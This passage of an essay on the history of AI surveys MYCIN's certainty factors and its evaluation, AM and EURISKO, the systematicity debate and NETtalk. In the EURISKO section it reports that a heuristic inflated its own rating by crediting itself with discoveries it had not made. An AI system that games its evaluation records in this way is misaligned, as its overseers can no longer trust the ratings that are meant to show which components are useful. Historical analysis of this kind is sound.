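- then there is evidence for *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

MYCIN worked backwards from its goals. To identify the organism causing a patient's meningitis, it looked up the rules with conclusions about organisms and made their conditions into new goals. It then looked for rules that would settle those conditions, and prompted the doctor for any information it needed about the patient.

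The numbers in the rule are certainty factors. A positive factor supports a conclusion, a negative one counts against it, and 1 means certainty. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter in Bruce Buchanan and Shortliffe's 1984 book on MYCIN, explains that the program needed a way to add up inconclusive evidence because the doctors who supplied the rules used phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to".

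Suppose that one rule supports *E. coli* with a certainty factor of 0.6 and another supports it with 0.4. For two positive certainty factors X and Y, MYCIN used the formula X + Y(1 − X), which gives

0.6 + 0.4(1 − 0.6) = 0.76

The first rule gives support of 0.6, which is 0.4 short of certainty, and the second rule closes four tenths of that gap, bringing the total to 0.76. The order makes no difference, since 0.4 + 0.6(1 − 0.4) is also 0.76. Each new piece of supporting evidence raises the total, but never above 1.

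The formula had some odd consequences. When three findings are present and each supports the same conclusion with a certainty factor of 0.5, the combined certainty depends on how the designers wrote the rules. Three separate rules give 0.875, while a single rule that applies when at least one of the findings is present gives only 0.5. Weak evidence can also add up quickly. Twenty-two rules with certainty factors of 0.1 give a combined certainty of about 0.9, even if most of them reflect the same underlying fact.

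Negative evidence caused a more practical problem. MYCIN originally added up the evidence for and against a conclusion separately, then subtracted the second total from the first. Eight or nine supporting rules might bring the total in favour to 0.999, but a single opposing rule of 0.8 would reduce the result to 0.199. MYCIN ignored any result of 0.2 or less, so one rule could cancel all the others. Bill van Melle, a member of the project, changed the calculation. When two certainty factors have opposite signs, the new formula adds them and divides the sum by 1 minus the smaller of their absolute values. The same evidence then gives 0.199/0.2, or about 0.99. The designers could find and correct this fault because they knew what the calculation was for.

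The designers were less clear about what the numbers meant. Some came from published statistics, but most combined how likely an organism was with how dangerous it would be to miss. *Pseudomonas*, for instance, got extra weight because it is often fatal and resists many antibiotics. A low number could also mean that whoever wrote the rule was unsure about it. So a doctor who read "0.4" could follow the arithmetic without knowing whether the number expressed likelihood, danger or doubt. The designers knew of sounder methods, but some preferred to ask experts for one number per rule instead of two or more. Heckerman and Shortliffe later argued in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* that a representation based on probability theory overcomes many of the limitations of certainty factors.

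### The comparison with physicians

Despite these difficulties, MYCIN gave good advice. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, tested it on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose the cases from hospital records. Five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student received the same written summaries as MYCIN and recommended a treatment for each patient. With MYCIN's recommendation and the treatment the patient had actually received, there were ten recommendations per case.

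Eight specialists from other institutions then judged the recommendations. They did not know who had made each one, or that any had come from a computer. They rated each as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable. In the table, "acceptable" covers the first two ratings.

| Source of the treatment | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases in which five or more of the eight judges accepted it, out of 10 | Cases in which it missed a treatable cause |
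|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists, on average | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN got 52 acceptable ratings, the most of any source, and the best Stanford specialist got 50. Yu and colleagues found a statistically significant difference among the ten sources overall, but this does not establish that MYCIN was better than the best specialist. The experts also disagreed considerably with one another. In the three cases where MYCIN did not get enough support, it had prescribed penicillin alone, and many judges wanted a combination of two drugs.

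The doctors who had treated the patients were more cautious, giving two or three drugs in eight of the cases. In six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. MYCIN covered every treatable cause with fewer drugs.

The test used only ten cases, and the program worked from summaries that people had prepared. Still, the test was careful, and it supports the claim that hand-written rules could match specialists at a narrow but difficult task. Yu and colleagues attributed the result to MYCIN's detailed, up-to-date knowledge and to its checking for rare diseases in every case. This explanation is plausible, but their experiment did not separate the effects of these factors.

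### Making the numbers coarser

According to Buchanan and Shortliffe's book, William Clancey and Greg Cooper tested one component of MYCIN in 1979, the certainty factors in its rules, to see how much the program's conclusions depended on their exact values. MYCIN stored these factors on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Clancey and Cooper rounded them to coarser scales and reran ten meningitis cases.

| Intervals between 0 and 1 | Positive values left | Cases in which the list of organisms changed, out of 10 | Cases in which the treatment changed, out of 10 |
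|---|---|---|---|
| Ten | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Five | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Four | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Three | 0.333, 0.666 and 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Two | 0.5 and 1 | 9 | 3 |

Even with three intervals, nine of the ten patients would have received the same treatment. With two, where every positive certainty factor became 0, 0.5 or 1, seven would have.

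The calculation for 0.6 and 0.4 helps to explain why. On the coarsest scale both numbers become 0.5, and they combine to give 0.75, which is almost the same as 0.76. Other features of MYCIN made the exact numbers matter even less. Its chains of reasoning were short, and a single rule often settled a conclusion. One antibiotic can also work against many organisms, so the list of organisms could change without affecting the treatment.

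The sudden change at two intervals probably comes from the values experts chose. They had most often used certainty factors near 0.8 for strong evidence and near 0.2 for weak evidence, and rounding to the nearest half turns 0.8 into 1 (certainty) and 0.2 into 0 (no evidence). MYCIN apparently needed to distinguish strong evidence from weak, and both from certainty, but rarely needed to distinguish 0.7 from 0.8.

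In 1976 Clancey claimed that MYCIN was insensitive to large changes in certainty factors above 0.2. Victor Yu, who wrote the meningitis rules, replied that this was certainly untrue of those rules, where he had carefully graded weak evidence in steps of 0.05. Yet in the 1979 experiment, rounding the certainty factors to the nearest 0.1 changed the list of organisms in only one meningitis case and changed no treatments. Ten cases are too few to rule out that Yu's finer steps matter for some patients, but he seems to have overestimated how much their precision contributed.

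### Rules without reasons

MYCIN could also answer questions about its own reasoning. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, another chapter of the book, traces this ability to a debugging command Shortliffe had added, which displayed the rule behind MYCIN's current question. The researchers realised that doctors might find the rule helpful too, if it appeared in English.

In one consultation, MYCIN prompts the doctor to enter whether a patient is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. The doctor types "WHY". MYCIN displays a message that the answer will help determine whether the patient is immunosuppressed, along with the rule that connects the two. The doctor types "WHY" again and learns that immunosuppression is relevant to whether the patient has received corticosteroids. A third "WHY" brings up Rule 543, which connects corticosteroids to the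 organisms that might be causing the patient's meningitis.

Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, found that these answers were much less useful to students than he had hoped. GUIDON, a teaching program he had built using MYCIN's rules, could show a student that corticosteroids were evidence for *E. coli*, but not that they weaken the immune system and leave the patient open to bacteria that normally live in the body. That reason was missing from MYCIN, whose rules did not even include the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

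Clancey's best-known example is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The reason for the rule is that the drug binds to growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth, which people do not want. MYCIN contained only the age limit and the prohibition. It could follow the rule, but it could not, in Beisbart's terms, reason with the explanation. A doctor who knows the reason can also decide when to break the rule, for example if no other available drug would save the child's life.

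The rules also left much of MYCIN's problem-solving method unstated. Some conditions only prevented pointless questions. One rule checked that the patient was over 17 before asking about alcoholism, although age was not evidence for the diagnosis. The order of conditions could reflect a doctor's strategy, but MYCIN had no record of that strategy. The order of the rules themselves was arbitrary. MYCIN might ask about alcoholism before corticosteroids simply because someone had entered the alcoholism rule first, and a student who asked why could be given no better reason.

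When Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not, or explained them slowly and hesitantly. Experienced doctors could use a rule without being able to say why it worked, because they no longer needed the intermediate steps. The missing explanations were therefore not simply the result of designers failing to write down what the experts knew. Clancey also doubted that MYCIN would diagnose better if it reasoned through every step of a disease, because many of those steps cannot be observed.

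Clancey tried to supply some of the missing reasons. He wrote a program that related MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis to the general course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For a rule connecting alcoholism with the bacterium *Diplococcus*, the program's explanation was that alcoholism can let organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and weakens the patient's defences. The reader still had to know that *Diplococcus* lives in the mouth and throat, and that it can travel in the blood from the lungs to the membranes around the brain.

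Even a satisfying reason may be false. Medical students learned to associate low glucose in the spinal fluid with bacterial meningitis by imagining bacteria eating the glucose. Clancey noted that biological research had discredited this story, although it still helped students remember a useful rule. In the 1970s, he and his colleagues thought explanations of rules objectively documented why the rules were correct. He later called them design rationales that people construct afterwards, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993). They can help people interpret and improve a rule, but they do not prove that it is right.

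## Whether the symbolic accounts were true

A programmer can give a procedure any name without changing how the computer runs it. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher who wrote symbolic programs himself, thought this freedom had misled his colleagues. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), he complained about "wishful mnemonics", names such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL that described what programmers hoped their procedures would do.

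A programmer who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND is assuming what the program ought to demonstrate, and the name may lead the programmer and everyone else to believe it. McDermott suggested calling the loop something like G0034, the kind of label that the programming language LISP generates when a program needs a new symbol. The programmer should then try to show, from what G0034 does, that it carries out some part of understanding.

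McDermott thought that the General Problem Solver's name had caused a lot of needless excitement, and that "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher" would have been better. Changing the name removes the suggestion that the program can solve problems in general, but the designers' account of its components remains accurate. Even with every procedure renamed, a reader could see that one of them compares two expressions and that another uses the difference to choose an operator. The account of MYCIN's certainty factors is weaker, because MYCIN's designers had never settled what the numbers meant.

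McDermott gave examples and did not survey the field, so his article doesn't show how common the mistake was. He ended it by saying that people in other fields would turn out to have equally bad faults.

### Hamburgers, chairs and sums

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002) made a similar criticism of semantic networks, which store knowledge as labelled points joined by labelled links. One link might connect "hamburger" to "food", and another "chair" to "furniture". Yudkowsky argued that if someone replaced all the labels with random ones, such as G0025, nobody could work out whether G0025 had meant "hamburger" or "chair". He cited the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who had compared the problem to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary.

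This claim is probably too strong for a very large network. Hamburgers and chairs have different connections to other things, and a patient codebreaker might be able to match the pattern of connections to what people know about the world. Harnad had considered this possibility and pointed out that people who decipher ancient scripts already have a language and experience of the world. The codebreaker would be supplying the meaning from outside the network.

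People also supplied much of the meaning in working symbolic programs. If MYCIN's programmers had renamed "corticosteroids" as G0025 everywhere except in the questions it showed the doctor, the program would have recommended the same drugs. The doctor would still have read a question about corticosteroids, looked at the patient's notes and typed an answer. A full account of how MYCIN gave good advice therefore has to include the doctor who interpreted its questions.

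Yudkowsky thought that symbolic designers often described intelligence at too high a level. In his parable about this mistake, researchers want a machine to add but don't know how addition works. They build an expert system that stores separate facts, such as 2 + 2 = 4 and 21 + 16 = 37. The system would need about eighteen billion billion entries to cover every pair of 32-bit numbers. The researchers launch large projects to collect the missing facts, and optimists blame earlier failures on slow computers.

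An ordinary processor adds numbers in binary, one column at a time, without storing any of these facts. Each of the 32 columns combines two digits and a carry, so the same eight cases cover them all.

The researchers in the parable could explain every part of their system. For example, the entry for twenty-one and sixteen is there to produce thirty-seven, and it does. But this explains one answer without explaining the ability to add. By Cummins's standards, this analysis is poor because each part does the same kind of thing as the whole, and the way the parts fit together contributes almost nothing.

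Yudkowsky acknowledged that even if such a project would fail in the way he described, this would not prove that real AI projects had failed for the same reason. He also thought the comparison was unfair to the arithmetic system. Its table would have real regularities, from which a Martian who didn't know the code's purpose could deduce that it was about addition. For example, one token would leave every other token unchanged, so it would have to be zero. The arithmetic table would pass the renaming test, but Yudkowsky believed that a semantic network would not.

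He thought that semantic networks left out several levels, including the sensory imagery from which people build concepts. Later language models are evidence that sensory imagery is not necessary, since networks trained only on text learned to answer ordinary questions about hamburgers and chairs. Their success does not support semantic networks, however, because they use distributed representations instead of the bare tokens of a semantic network.

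### How AM reached the prime numbers

Douglas Lenat changed his mind about what the components of his program AM had contributed. He wrote AM for his doctorate at Stanford, which he finished in 1976. The program looked for interesting ideas in elementary mathematics, starting with about a hundred concepts, such as sets, lists and equality, and about 240 heuristics.

AM stored each concept in a record with places for its definition, examples, relations to other concepts and estimated worth. It also kept an agenda of tasks, such as finding examples of a new concept, with reasons for each. AM chose the task with the highest rating and applied the relevant heuristics, which could fill in a record, create a concept or add tasks to the agenda. Lenat described this as heuristic search, with the heuristics meant to steer AM towards promising ideas among an enormous number of dull ones.

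The results were impressive. Ken Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, traced how AM got from lists to number theory, after rebuilding part of the program at MIT:

1. Lenat had supplied a test for whether two lists are equal. AM generalised it into a test for whether they are the same size.
2. A heuristic called CANONIZE looked for a standard form that would make any two lists of the same size equal. It replaced every element with the symbol T, so that (a b c) and (x y z) both became (T T T).
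3. Lenat named these lists of Ts "Numbers". AM went on to define operations such as addition and multiplication on them.
4. AM found that some numbers had factorisations that were pairs, and made a new concept from this. The concept was the prime numbers.
5. AM restricted addition to primes and found that the results were the even numbers. It therefore proposed Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians had known since 1742.

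AM had produced lists of identical symbols, and Lenat's name for them in the third step connected them with the numbers people use for counting. Haase considered the objection that this hardly matters if the program behaves as though it had numbers. His more serious complaint was about CANONIZE, which looked like a general method for forming abstractions but worked only once. It could recognise only a few simple differences between lists, and the concept it produced had no structure that CANONIZE could work on again. Haase thought that heuristics of this kind contributed significantly to AM's eventual failure to progress further.

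Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used the program AM to illustrate a wider problem with AI research. They found its techniques obscure despite its performance. They warned that a researcher may publish a theory of how a program works that does not match the program in detail. The program's success then seems to support the theory, so nobody examines the theory in any other way.

Lenat conceded many of their points about AM. His thesis listed more than 240 separate rules, but he had often combined several into one piece of code, so the program contained only about 150, some of them very large. The rules that suggested new tasks were in one long list, and AM ran all of them whenever its best remaining task had a low enough rating. Lenat maintained that he had described the control structure correctly and that the complications were inside the rules. Even so, the thesis made it seem much easier to say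 what each rule contributed than it was.

### LISP and mathematics

In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat gave a different explanation of AM's success. He described AM as a system that wrote programs by making small changes to short pieces of LISP. Because LISP was closely related to mathematics, many of these changes turned one useful mathematical concept into another. Lenat and John Seely Brown developed this explanation in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984), which the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published in the same issue as Ritchie and Hanna's critique.

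AM's first step towards numbers shows what they meant. LISP programmers usually define an operation on a list by dealing with its first element and then applying the same definition to the rest. Two lists are equal if both are empty, or if neither is empty and:

- their first elements are equal, and
- the rest of one list is equal to the rest of the other.

Deleting the first condition turns the test for equality into a test for equal length, which is the idea behind counting. The definition no longer compares the elements, and only removes one from each list until at least one list is empty. It accepts (a b c) and (x y z), because they run out together, and rejects (a b c) and (x y).

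AM could make this change without any insight into numbers, since deleting a condition is a simple way to alter a program. In a different notation, the same edit might have produced nonsense. McCarthy had built ties to the foundations of mathematics into LISP when he designed it, so LISP partly explains AM's discoveries, though Lenat had used it without thinking of it as a source of mathematical ideas.

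AM still used its heuristics to choose among the new definitions, but choosing is much easier when a large share of the candidates are good.

If AM's discoveries came mainly from its heuristics, it should still make many of them when its concepts are written in a less convenient notation; if they came mainly from LISP, they should become rare. Lenat came close to making this comparison by accident when he tried to use AM's methods to discover new heuristics, also written in LISP. Small changes to a good heuristic almost always produced one that was useless or worse. This supports the LISP explanation, but not conclusively, because heuristics differ from mathematical concepts in other ways. For example, a program can quickly find examples of a new kind of list, but it may need a long run to find out whether a new heuristic is any good.

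In 1987 the computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a success in its behaviour but a methodological failure, because researchers had not done the follow-up studies needed to understand it. Lenat had done some experiments, and the *Results* chapter of his 1976 thesis has sections on adding or removing concepts, tampering with heuristics, and applying AM to plane geometry. But removing a heuristic could not show whether LISP had made it easy for the heuristic to work, because losing a useful heuristic would worsen AM's performance either way.

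Other researchers could not check the original code for decades because Lenat's files were password-protected. After his death in 2023, programmers found the source code of AM and its successor EURISKO in a Stanford archive, and someone has since run EURISKO with almost no changes, according to *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*. It may now be possible to test how changing the notation affects the results while keeping the heuristics the same.

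### EURISKO

Lenat based the design of EURISKO on his new explanation. He wanted small changes to a heuristic to produce sensible variants, as small changes to a list definition had in AM. He therefore split each heuristic into dozens of labelled slots for its conditions, actions and other properties, instead of writing it as one block of LISP.

One of EURISKO's heuristics, for instance, recommended splitting an agenda into about three pieces if it had more than four times as many tasks as the average agenda. If a program changes "four" to "five", the rule becomes slightly more cautious, but if it deletes an arbitrary piece of the code, the rule may split every agenda or not run at all.

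Lenat reported that most changes now produced meaningful variants. He tested EURISKO in eight areas, including number theory, the design of three-dimensional computer chips and the discovery of heuristics. This success is better evidence for his explanation than anything he could have said about AM afterwards, because he used the explanation to change the design and got the effect he expected. The evidence is still limited, since Lenat built the language, chose the tasks and judged which variants were meaningful.

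Some of EURISKO's components were useful for reasons other than the one Lenat intended. He stored the program's control procedure in the same form as its other knowledge so that EURISKO could improve it, but its attempts always caused bugs. However, the explicit procedure made it easier for EURISKO to explain what it was doing and to detect infinite loops and rules that took too long.

EURISKO could also overrate its own heuristics. It gave each one a numerical rating based partly on the discoveries credited to it. Lenat found that one new heuristic had reached nearly the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program found something valuable. The ratings were meant to identify useful heuristics, but this one had earned its rating only by altering the records.

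EURISKO became famous for designing fleets for Traveller, a science-fiction game, and Lenat won national tournaments with its designs in 1981 and 1982. According to the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, he would leave the program running overnight and check it in the morning, sometimes removing errors or unpromising heuristics. Lenat credited himself with about 60 per cent of the first victory and EURISKO with 40, and thought that neither could have won alone. An account that described only the program would therefore omit Lenat's contribution, which he considered the larger one.

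### The argument from systematicity

AM shows that a symbolic designer can be wrong about which parts matter. It does not show that explicit symbols explain nothing, and in 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that they explain something connectionism cannot. Their article, *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, did not depend on the success of any particular program. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

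1. Anyone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John", and the same is true of many other pairs of related thoughts. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this systematicity.
2. This is not a coincidence, so a theory of how the mind is organised should explain it.
3. In a symbolic system, the expression for "John loves Mary" contains separate symbols for John, loving and Mary, and the system's processes respond to how these are arranged. The system can represent "Mary loves John" with the same symbols in a different order.
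4. A connectionist network could have one unit for the first thought and an unrelated unit for the second. It could then have either without the other, so being connectionist does not explain why a mind has both.
5. A network could be organised so that its states had reusable parts and its processes responded to their arrangement. But it would then just be a way of running a symbolic system.

Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the mind is organised symbolically and that connectionism can at most describe how the brain implements this organisation. Their argument concerns the ability to have a thought, whether or not one believes it, since someone can understand "Mary loves John" and still be sure that she doesn't.

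They compared two ways of knowing a language. A tourist who has memorised a phrasebook may know how to say that John loves Mary but not that Mary loves John. A speaker who knows the words and the grammar can say both. The explanation also predicts the effect of adding a component. A speaker who learns the name "Sue" can say that Sue loves John and that Mary loves Sue without learning each sentence separately.

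The symbolic account is a much better functional account than the one the arithmetic researchers could give. In it, each symbol does a simple job, the ability depends on how the symbols combine, and the same few symbols account for many thoughts.

### Smolensky's reply

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a way for distributed representations to have parts, which he set out in full in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures in Connectionist Systems* (1990). He rejected the view that a network must either have a separate unit for every thought or merely run a symbolic program.

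Suppose John is the pattern (1, 2) over two units and Mary is (3, 1). Adding the patterns gives (4, 3) whoever loves whom, so addition alone loses the difference. Smolensky's method also gives each role a pattern. Let the lover be (1, 1) and the loved one be (1, −1). To put a person in a role, multiply each number in the person's pattern by each number in the role's pattern, which gives four numbers. Then add the results for the two people. (The verb is the same in both sentences, so this example leaves it out.)

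| Pattern | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John as lover | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Mary as loved one | 3 | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| **John loves Mary** | 4 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| Mary as lover | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| John as loved one | 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| **Mary loves John** | 4 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

The two sentences now have different patterns, and a network can recover who does what. It can find the lover in "John loves Mary" by averaging units 1 and 2, which gives 1, and units 3 and 4, which gives 2. The result is (1, 2), which represents John. Yet no unit stands for John, and all four help to encode both people.

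Smolensky argued that a connectionist network does more than implement a symbolic system. Its behavior depends on the activity of its individual units, and symbols describe it only approximately, roughly as Newtonian mechanics describes a world governed by quantum mechanics.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that this did not meet the challenge. In a symbolic system, the symbol for John is present whenever the sentence is, and can affect what the system does. In Smolensky's network, the pattern (1, 2) appears nowhere among the numbers 4, −2, 3 and 1, although someone can calculate it from them. They also objected that although a designer could make a network systematic in this way, nothing about connectionism required it.

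### Aizawa's objection

The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa pointed out that nothing about symbolic systems requires it either. He developed this objection in *The Systematicity Arguments* (2003). A small example is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose a symbolic program can build any expression that its grammar allows, and consider two possible grammars:

- A thought consists of a person, "loves" and a person. A person is John or Mary.
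- A thought consists of a lover, "loves" and a loved one. The only lover is John, and the only loved one is Mary.

A grammar that uses structured symbols can allow both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", or only the first. To explain systematicity, Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore need to assume that the mind has a grammar that allows both. A connectionist can make a similar assumption about how a network's weights are arranged.

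Aizawa thought that a good explanation should not need an extra assumption chosen to fit the fact it explains, and he illustrated this with astronomy. Mercury and Venus always appear fairly close to the Sun. Ptolemy's followers could reproduce this by giving the two planets motions that kept pace with the Sun's, but their theory would have allowed other motions. In Copernicus's theory, the two planets must appear near the Sun because their orbits are inside the Earth's. Aizawa argued that, by this standard, neither symbolic AI nor connectionism explains systematicity.

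Aizawa's objection is convincing against the claim that symbols alone explain the ability, and the zookeeping program's faulty ostrich rule is a small practical example. The objection is weaker against a designer who wrote the first grammar and can say exactly why the program handles both sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn were trying to explain human minds, which have no such designer, so they needed evidence that people have the right kind of grammar, not just that a program could.

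### Lake and Baroni's experiments

The cognitive scientists Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested whether networks would become systematic through training. In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018), they trained networks to turn commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. The networks also learned the command "jump" by itself. When tested on combinations such as "jump twice", the best of them got about 1 per cent right. Fodor and Pylyshyn would have expected this result from a system that had learned phrases instead of a grammar.

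Lake and Baroni had much more success in *Human-like Systematic Generalization through a Meta-learning Neural Network* (2023). This time they compared a network with 25 people learning an invented language. The participants saw 14 examples in which words stood for coloured circles or ways of arranging them. "Dax" meant a red circle and "dax fep" meant three red circles, so "fep" presumably meant "three times". "Zup" meant a yellow circle, so the correct response to "zup fep" was three yellow circles, even though the participants had never seen that combination.

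The network was a transformer, like today's language models, but much smaller. Lake and Baroni trained it on 100,000 episodes, each with a different set of rules. The words changed meaning between episodes, so memorising them was useless, and the network had to infer each episode's rules from a few examples.

| Who or what answered | Exactly correct answers |
|---|---|
| People | 80.7% |
| Lake and Baroni's network | 82.4% |
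| GPT-4, a general language model | 58.0% |

The network also made some of the same mistakes as people, such as giving one circle for each word. This is less surprising because Lake and Baroni had included common human mistakes in some of the training answers. The GPT-4 figure is for one model in 2023 and is weak evidence of how later models perform.

The same training method reduced errors on the "jump" test to below 1 per cent, but the network still got everything wrong when the correct sequences were longer than those it had practised on. A program with an explicit rule for "twice" would have handled these sequences, because its rule works at any length.

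These results refute the idea that a network must run a hand-written grammar to behave systematically. They do not fully answer Fodor and Pylyshyn, who wanted to know why we should expect systematicity, not just whether a network could achieve it. Lake and Baroni answer that practice with many small languages produces it, which explains what caused the ability but not what the units do. However, the people in the experiment made errors about a fifth of the time, so their systematicity was not quite as dependable as Fodor and Pylyshyn's first premise suggests, at least in an unfamiliar language.

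Later researchers have disagreed about how far the method extends. *Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf et al., 2025) applied it to puzzles in which a network had to combine changes to shapes on a grid, such as moving and recolouring them. The network had only 5.7 million weights, but it did better on new combinations than several much larger language models of the time. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt et al., 2025) argued that the method works only under narrow conditions, and that nobody had yet shown human-like systematicity in a neural network.

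In *An Explainable Transformer Circuit for Compositional Generalization*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025) tried to find out how a network does such a task. They trained a small transformer to work out rules from examples, identified the components responsible, and used ablation to check their account. They could then describe the network's method as something like a program, though they had not written it.

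## What connectionist designers know and do not know

In the 1980s, the commercial text-to-speech machine DECtalk turned English spelling into sounds much as a symbolic designer would, by looking up common and irregular words in a table and applying pronunciation rules to the rest. In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) described NETtalk, a neural network that learned the same task from examples. They knew exactly how they had built it, but they had to study the trained network to find out how it pronounced words.

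### What the designers chose

NETtalk read text through a window seven characters wide and had to give the sound of the middle character. For example, when the window covered "a cat" with a space on either side, the middle character was "c" and the correct answer was the "k" sound. The window then moved by one character.

| Choice | What Sejnowski and Rosenberg used |
|---|---|
| Input | Seven groups of 29 units, with one unit in each group switched on to show which character was there |
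| Output | 21 units for features of speech sounds and punctuation, and 5 for stress and syllable boundaries |
| Architecture | One hidden layer, usually of 80 units |
| Objective | The smallest possible squared difference between the actual and correct outputs |
| Data | Transcripts of a child talking, and words from a pocket dictionary |
| Learning rule | Backpropagation, with a change to the weights after each word |
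| Starting weights | Random numbers between −0.3 and 0.3 |

Sejnowski and Rosenberg had reasons for many of these choices. They used a window because nearby letters carry much of the information about how to pronounce a letter, and they stopped at seven characters because their computer was slow. If this was right, a wider window should improve accuracy. When they widened it to eleven characters, accuracy on common words after 55 passes rose from 95 to 97.5 per cent.

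Designers made the starting weights random so that the hidden units could become different from one another. If all the hidden units started with the same weights, they would give the same output and receive the same correction, so they would remain identical. But random starting weights also mean that what a particular unit ends up doing depends partly on chance.

The designers had less to say about why there were 80 hidden units. They tried several numbers and found that larger ones gave better results, but they did not have a list of 80 jobs for the units to do.

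Training supplied everything else. There were 203 × 80 connections from the inputs to the hidden units and 80 × 26 from the hidden units to the outputs, which makes 18,320. Adding one threshold for each of the 309 units gives the 18,629 weights that Sejnowski and Rosenberg reported. (That total includes thresholds for the 203 input units, which presumably did nothing, since the text alone determined whether those units were on.)

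### How well NETtalk read

| Training | Test | Sounds correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 words of the child's speech | The same words | 95% |
| 1,024 words of the child's speech | The next 439 words from the same child | 78% |
| 1,000 common words, no hidden units | The same words | 82% |
| 1,000 common words, 120 hidden units | The same words | 98% |
| 1,000 common words, 120 hidden units | A dictionary of 20,012 words | 77% |
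| The same, then five passes through the dictionary | The dictionary | 90% |

These figures are for individual sounds, so they are higher than figures for whole words would be. If errors were independent, a network that got 95 per cent of sounds right would pronounce about 74 per cent of six-letter words perfectly, and one that got 77 per cent right would pronounce only about 21 per cent perfectly. But many of the mistakes were small, such as confusing the "th" in "thesis" with the "th" in "these". Sejnowski and Rosenberg played the output through DECtalk's voice and found the child's text understandable after ten passes of training.

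The network had not simply memorised the dictionary. Sejnowski and Rosenberg added random noise to all the weights and found that changes averaging 0.25 made little difference. From this they calculated that about four bits per weight would be enough, or about 80,000 bits for the 80-unit network. Storing the dictionary, with its stress marks, took nearly two million. NETtalk's weights must have encoded regularities in English spelling, but this calculation does not show what they were.

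The network without hidden units got 82 per cent of sounds right. In such a network, each letter in the window adds to or subtracts from each output unit's total, as the inputs did in the single-unit bird recogniser. A hidden unit can respond to a combination of letters, and adding hidden units raised the score on common words by 16 percentage points. So the designers knew what the hidden layer as a whole contributed, even though they had not decided what any unit in it should do.

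### Why the hidden units are hard to explain

Sejnowski and Rosenberg examined a network with 80 hidden units that had reached 95 per cent accuracy on the common words. For each letter, about a fifth of the hidden units were highly active and most of the others were nearly off. One unit responded only to vowels and a few others had similarly clear roles, but most helped encode several regularities.

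This was a distributed representation, which makes it difficult to explain how the units produce an answer. A unit that takes part in several unrelated regularities has no short, accurate description. And because about 16 units are active for each letter, even a correct description of one unit explains only a small part of the answer.

The units also interact. A unit whose total input is E has the output

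P(E) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−E</sup>)

This function rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve. Suppose one connection adds 2 to a unit's total. If the other connections add up to 0, the output rises from 0.5 to 0.88. If they add up to 4, it rises only from 0.982 to 0.998. The same connection therefore matters a lot in one word and hardly at all in another, and a reader cannot tell which from its weight alone. The hidden units feed output units with the same curve, so the difficulty arises there too.

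Finally, many different sets of weights work about equally well. Some differ only in the order of the hidden units. Swapping two units and all their connections does not change what the network does, and 80 units can be ordered in more than 10<sup>118</sup> ways. Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained many networks but could not find units in different networks that had the same function, whereas every unit would have a counterpart if the networks differed only in order. Pronouncing English apparently does not require the units to have any particular set of roles, so a designer cannot tell from the task alone which roles they have in a trained network.

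Gyges suggests in *Do we understand how neural networks work?* that if a large system had no waste in it, the only correct explanation of its behaviour might be the entire system, which nobody could hold in mind. But NETtalk worked almost as well with noise in every weight, so a correct explanation of it could leave out a lot of detail.

### Vowels and consonants

Sejnowski and Rosenberg made more progress by studying the hidden units together. The training words contained 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, such as "c" with the "k" sound. For each pairing, the researchers calculated each hidden unit's average activity, which gave a list of 80 numbers, one per unit. They then used a clustering procedure that joins the most similar lists into groups, and those groups into larger ones, until all the lists form a single tree.

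The main division in the tree separated all the vowels from all the consonants. Within the vowels, pairings with the same letter tended to cluster together. The consonants were grouped more by how similar they sounded. Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks that started with different random weights. After training, the networks' weights were completely different, but their trees were the same apart from some details.

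A small example shows how this can happen. The numbers below are invented, and each network has only two hidden units.

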